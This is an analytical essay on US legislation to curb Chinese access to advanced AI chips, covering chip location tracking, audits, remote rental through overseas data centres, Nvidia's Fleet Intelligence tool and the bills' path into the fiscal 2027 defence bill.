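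"They never put anything in writing," Foster added, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. A sponsor's memory of an unrecorded conversation is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with information from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The group quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

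Trade associations have argued that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. This is fair, although the government could start with a few high-risk countries.

CSIS points out that a chip's failure to send a signal does not prove that it was diverted, because some data centres are deliberately kept off the internet and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. The House responded by accepting audits, which need no connection. Signals would still help inspectors decide which buildings to visit. In the Megaspeed case, a list of chips that were not sending signals would have given officials a better starting point than import volumes.

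Critics of the original six-month deadline also pointed out that major chip redesigns take two to three years, but the bill's first phase never depended on new designs. Sen. Tom Cotton's office wrote in 2025 that later mechanisms had a longer timetable to fit the industry's development cycle. The June text adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

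### Security weaknesses

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could target a tracking mechanism. American and allied customers use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw might learn where sensitive government systems are or shut them down. The group compares the plan to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T exposed a major flaw in that access a year later.

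The Action Fund replies that AI chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use, and that adding location would require little technical change. This supports the claim that the change is small, but it doesn't show that the change is safe, because an attacker has much more use for the location of an ally's military computers than for their temperature.

The fear of a remote shutdown came mainly from the Senate bill's study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. The House removed that study in its July 2025 draft and added a clause stating that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch or to undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The June 2026 text keeps the clause. Under it, Congress would not be ordering a kill switch, and Commerce would need authority from outside the bill to require one. CSIS overstates the clause when it describes such features as prohibited.

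The worry about later laws is reasonable. Before the House bill existed, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. He told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which a chip would need a verified licence before it could connect.

### Weak audits

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, argues that the bill is too lenient because "periodic" audits may give a company time to prepare for inspectors or move incriminating equipment. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The bill's wording allows surprise visits but does not require them.

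The Supermicro indictment suggests that unannounced inspections would not be enough. As Cotton and Huizenga describe it in their letter, the accused built dummy servers, used hair dryers to remove the labels from the real ones, and stuck those labels on the dummies to fool auditors. An inspector who arrived unannounced and counted labels would still have been fooled. Checking each chip's secret key, either over a network or during the visit, would expose a dummy.

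Supporters value audits mainly because they work at offline sites. The June text allows combinations of methods, so Commerce could ask for both an audit and a cryptographic check, but it doesn't have to. Rehman also complains that better mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. But the deadlines are upper limits, and in March 2026 Cotton and Huizenga asked Commerce to start requiring technical safeguards without waiting for the bill to pass.

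### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to introduce its own location checks. In December 2025, *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl* (Szkutak, 2025) summarised a Reuters report that the company had built software that could identify the country a chip was in. The software, Fleet Intelligence, monitors the performance of a customer's GPUs and roughly estimates their location from the delay in communication between servers. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

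On November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive was due before Congress, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold.

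The announcement makes it harder for the industry to call software checks infeasible, since Nvidia, its largest member, now plans to require them. It does not show that the checks work against a dishonest customer, who might try to make chips in China appear to be in Malaysia. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and open source and can verify a GPU's integrity cryptographically. Outsiders can look for security holes in the open code, but the customer still runs the servers.

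CSIS warns that tracking could drive buyers to foreign suppliers. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. The bill's sponsors, by contrast, expect verified chips to be easier to export. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server reseller with a hub in Malaysia, gave their view some support. He told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle", but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

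Nvidia's requirement also leaves out some of the most likely smugglers. A shell company that buys servers through a reseller and ships them straight to China is not a cloud provider, so the announcement does not require it to install anything. The Chip Security Act would cover that sale because its requirement applies to the exported chip, regardless of the buyer's business.

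## Where members of Congress agree and disagree

Hardly anyone in Congress openly defends Chinese access to advanced American chips. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3, 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the two parties were "of one mind" on national security. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she had not come across an American of either party who wanted to let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. Both statements appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

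Members can easily agree on that, but it doesn't settle the harder cases, which involve companies like INF Tech, which works on finance and health care and rented its chips legally. Scott conflated such rentals, in which the chips stay outside China, with smuggling. He called it "unacceptable" that Chinese developers were reportedly using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, then said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

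Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his more guarded prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planning to, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements could be true even if Nvidia had checked its customers badly.

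### Renting and owning

Representative Michael Lawler, the House sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, considers rental a loophole in the export ban. In a statement from his office on the day the House passed the bill, he spoke of the chance to "finally close this loophole." FDD Action, an advocacy group, argues in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that if the law bars a company from acquiring a chip, the company should not be able to access the same chip through the cloud.

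This argument is strongest for training. A developer that trains a model on rented chips can copy the finished file to Shanghai, and cutting off the rental afterwards does not get the model back. Training can also be quick. The training run that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model would take about 50 days on INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, even if they were no faster than DeepSeek's older H800s. The Commerce Department's November rule gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, so a company that began such a run on the day the rule took effect could finish it more than a month before the deadline.

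On the other side, selling a chip to China is permanent. The chip can run there for years, for any customer, with no outsider watching. A chip rented in Malaysia still belongs to someone else, who keeps billing records and can cut off the customer's access. This power matters most once a model is in use, because a company then needs chips every day to answer its users' questions. The Chinese military would also take a risk by putting secret work on a foreign company's servers.

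Nobody made this case in the House debate, which lasted almost 14 minutes. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports that all 22 votes against the bill came from Republicans, the party of the bill's main sponsor and the president. The opponents may have thought rental was harmless, or may not have trusted the Commerce Department with such a broad power.

The executive branch already treats rental more leniently than ownership. Commerce presumes it will deny a licence to sell Blackwell chips to a buyer in China, but under the November rule it will consider, case by case, a licence for a Malaysian data centre that plans to rent the same chips to a Chinese company. The rule also leaves Chinese companies free to rent chips in the United States. This makes sense if the government thinks it can supervise rentals, especially domestic ones.

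The case for allowing rental is much stronger for a data centre in Virginia than for one in Jakarta, where Washington would depend on the operator to police its customers. Indosat could monitor INF Tech and cut it off, but it reportedly bought the servers only after lining up INF Tech as a customer, so it has good commercial reasons not to do either. Washington can threaten Indosat's future chip supply, but that would probably work too slowly to stop a training run that takes seven weeks.

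Members of Congress could settle much of the argument if they knew what share of their training Chinese developers do on rented chips, and how quickly a provider can recognise a use the government wants to stop. Commerce could ask for both facts in the licence applications it receives under the November rule.

### Chinese suppliers

Huang told the senators that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Developers write software for the chips they have, so a customer who leaves Nvidia for a Chinese supplier may not come back. On this view, a restriction makes American companies lose money now and influence later, while the customer still gets its computing power.

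Industry groups applied the argument to the Chip Security Act in a letter to congressional leaders dated September 3, 2026. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led the effort. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), the groups wrote that the bill would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted", and that merely creating an impression of deeper government control was harmful. This objection is too broad, because almost any export control creates that impression, including the ones the industry has lived with since 2022.

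Republican Senator Jim Banks, by contrast, describes an AI race "powered by the advanced chips" in which the winner gains military superiority. If chips decide the race, selling or renting them to China helps it directly, and Nvidia's market share matters little.

The best available test of these arguments came in May 2026, when the government licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind Blackwell. Nvidia said the licences had not generated much interest, and sales of the chip in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call. Easing the control did not win the customers back, which counts against both Huang's argument and the view that China is desperate for every American chip. Beijing may have discouraged the purchases, since its regulators had already alleged that an earlier Nvidia chip had backdoors.

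For the most powerful chips, however, the controls seem to have sent Chinese customers to Southeast Asia rather than to Chinese suppliers. INF Tech went to Jakarta for Blackwells, and smugglers have reportedly taken considerable risks to get others into China. Buyers don't usually pay smugglers extra for something they can get at home. Closing off Southeast Asia would reduce Chinese customers' computing power in the short run, but in the long run it would also guarantee Chinese chipmakers more customers, and Huang could be right about that.

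A separate worry is the effect on buyers who aren't Chinese. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a US licence for any advanced chip, and could decide that a Chinese supplier is less trouble. According to FDD Action (2026), the AI Overwatch Act, which Banks sponsors, would fast-track exports to allies for trusted American companies. That would help an American cloud company building in an allied country, but not necessarily a local one. If data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia start signing contracts for large numbers of Chinese chips over the next year or two, the industry's warning will have been right.

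### Statute or presidential discretion

Senate Democrats held a press conference on September 23, 2026, during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to demand votes on the chip bills. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, said, "Trump is the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls." Warren said Congress should set the policy through legislation instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China that include technology executives.

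They worry that a president who wants a trade deal can offer chips to get one. Commerce opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026 without a vote in Congress, and it could loosen the November rule in the same way. A statute would take that option away from the president, and Nvidia would have to persuade a majority of Congress rather than just the president.

White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", and accused Democrats of standing by while the Biden administration let critical technologies go overseas. Roll Call notes that Biden also allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips in China. The point about Biden is a fair answer to the charge that only Trump has been lenient, but it doesn't address Schumer's narrower complaint about negotiating over the controls.

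A stronger argument for discretion is that the executive branch can act faster than Congress. Senator Dave McCormick introduced his remote access bill in December 2025. Eleven months later the Senate had not passed it, while Commerce had written a rule and put it into force within days. A technical limit that Congress writes into law can be out of date within one generation of chips. Discretion also lets the president offer to relax a control in return for concessions.

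The AI Overwatch Act would write some of the policy into law. Banks introduced it on April 30, 2026, with Warren as co-lead and two more senators from each party, including Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts. It would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. It would also forbid blanket approvals for less advanced chips, so each export would need a license from Commerce. Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on who may use the chips and for what, or "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

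Banks and Warren give almost opposite reasons for supporting the same bill. In WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks says it will "reinforce President Trump's policy". Warren wants to stop Trump from bargaining that policy away. They can both be sincere, because a law that copies the current policy changes little until a president wants to abandon it. But the ban would last only 18 months. If it began in December 2026, it would end around June 2028, some seven months before Trump leaves office.

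The bill would also require Commerce to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence for a less advanced chip. Faisal describes this as a window for Congress to block the sale. Congress would have to pass a measure to do so, and the president could veto it, so a sale he wanted would go ahead unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him. The notice might be more useful as a chance for senators to criticise a licence publicly before the chips shipped.

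Events at Nvidia have made some Republicans less trusting as well. Jensen Huang resigned in November over his relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of connections to Chinese intelligence. He told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information. The board reinstated him 11 days later, saying that his return posed no national security risk and that the board had relied on input from senior levels of government. Republican Senator John Cornyn asked, "Based on what?" (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*). Schumer said that the administration's part in the decision showed why Congress had to act.

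Huang told the Banking Committee that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. If he testifies, senators can ask him whether the administration has ever changed a chip control in exchange for something from China. So far, the public evidence of such an exchange is mostly the timing of events.

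### Two cases

The measures treat renting chips to Chinese firms very differently from smuggling chips into China. For example, a Malaysian company that owns a data centre with 1,000 Blackwell GPUs could rent them all to a firm in Shanghai, or smugglers could load the servers onto a truck and get them into China.

| Measure | Shanghai firm rents the chips in Malaysia | Smugglers take the chips from Malaysia to China |
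|---|---|---|
| Export rules before November 2026 | Legal | Illegal, but hard to detect |
| Commerce rule, November 2026 | Supplying the data centre for this use requires a licence | Commerce can screen many buyers in advance, but has no new way to track the chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce may require a licence, after a risk finding | No effect |
| Chip Security Act | No effect, because the chips are where they should be | Could reveal the move, if Commerce requires good checks |
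| AI Overwatch Act, as Banks described it in July 2026 | No effect | Writes the ban into law, but adds no way to detect a breach |

Only the Chip Security Act would help find smuggled chips after they leave the data centre. The November rule already covers much of the chip rental business, at least for new shipments and large clusters, so the Remote Access Security Act would matter most for the gaps in that rule.

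A Shanghai firm that rented chips through a Singaporean front company might get past all of these measures. The chips would pass a location check, and the licence requirements would work only if the data centre found out who its customer really was.

The AI Overwatch Act's certification on remote access applies when Commerce licenses chips for export to a country such as China. It is meant to stop an approved buyer there from giving others remote access to the chips, and it does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia.

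### The defence bill

That may have changed in the negotiations over the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. Faisal reported on December 4, 2026, that the AI Overwatch Act now also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, in language McCormick backs. Faisal's report does not quote that language, and Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), published a day earlier, outlines the bills without mentioning remote access. The provision is plausible given McCormick's own bill, but it needs better confirmation.

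The effect depends on what the negotiators wrote. If they copied McCormick's bill, Commerce could require a licence for the rental itself, including in American data centres, but only after finding that such use "has demonstrated" a serious risk. If they put the November rule into law, a later administration could not simply repeal it, but the rule's gaps might remain. A ban with no licences would go further than either.

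Senators have been working since the summer to add the chip measures to the defence bill. Banks announced in July that he had secured a place for AI Overwatch in the Senate version. By September, Senate Armed Services chairman Roger Wicker had agreed to include Cotton's Chip Security Act in a large package of amendments. The MATCH Act, led by Ricketts, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and would not cover either of the Malaysian cases. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee.

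Lawmakers and advocates said the news about Huang had made new chip laws more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The news is a slightly odd reason to restrict rentals, because the most important suspicions about Megaspeed concern missing chips.

Scott was the last obstacle among the congressional leaders, because his committee handles export controls in the Senate. On December 3 he signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott signed off on attaching all three bills shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of December 4, they had not released the text, though Bloomberg expected it within days.

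A proposal in the defence bill can still be dropped before the final version. In 2025 the Senate passed another of Banks's proposals, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and the final defence bill did not include it. In his written statement for the hearing, Huang wrote that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first". Banks objected that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

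Trump's position on this year's measures is less clear. In the September statement, as Roll Call quoted it, Desai defended the administration's record but did not say whether the president would accept the bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wants the military spending in the defence bill, including money for the Iran war, and so will have to sign "almost anything" attached to it. That would make a veto unlikely, but the White House could still push to weaken the chip provisions before the final votes, as it did in 2025.

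Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, and expected Trump to win concessions in return. Marketplace published his estimate before the hearing. The odds have probably improved since then, because Scott's approval removed the last known objection from the leaders negotiating the bill.
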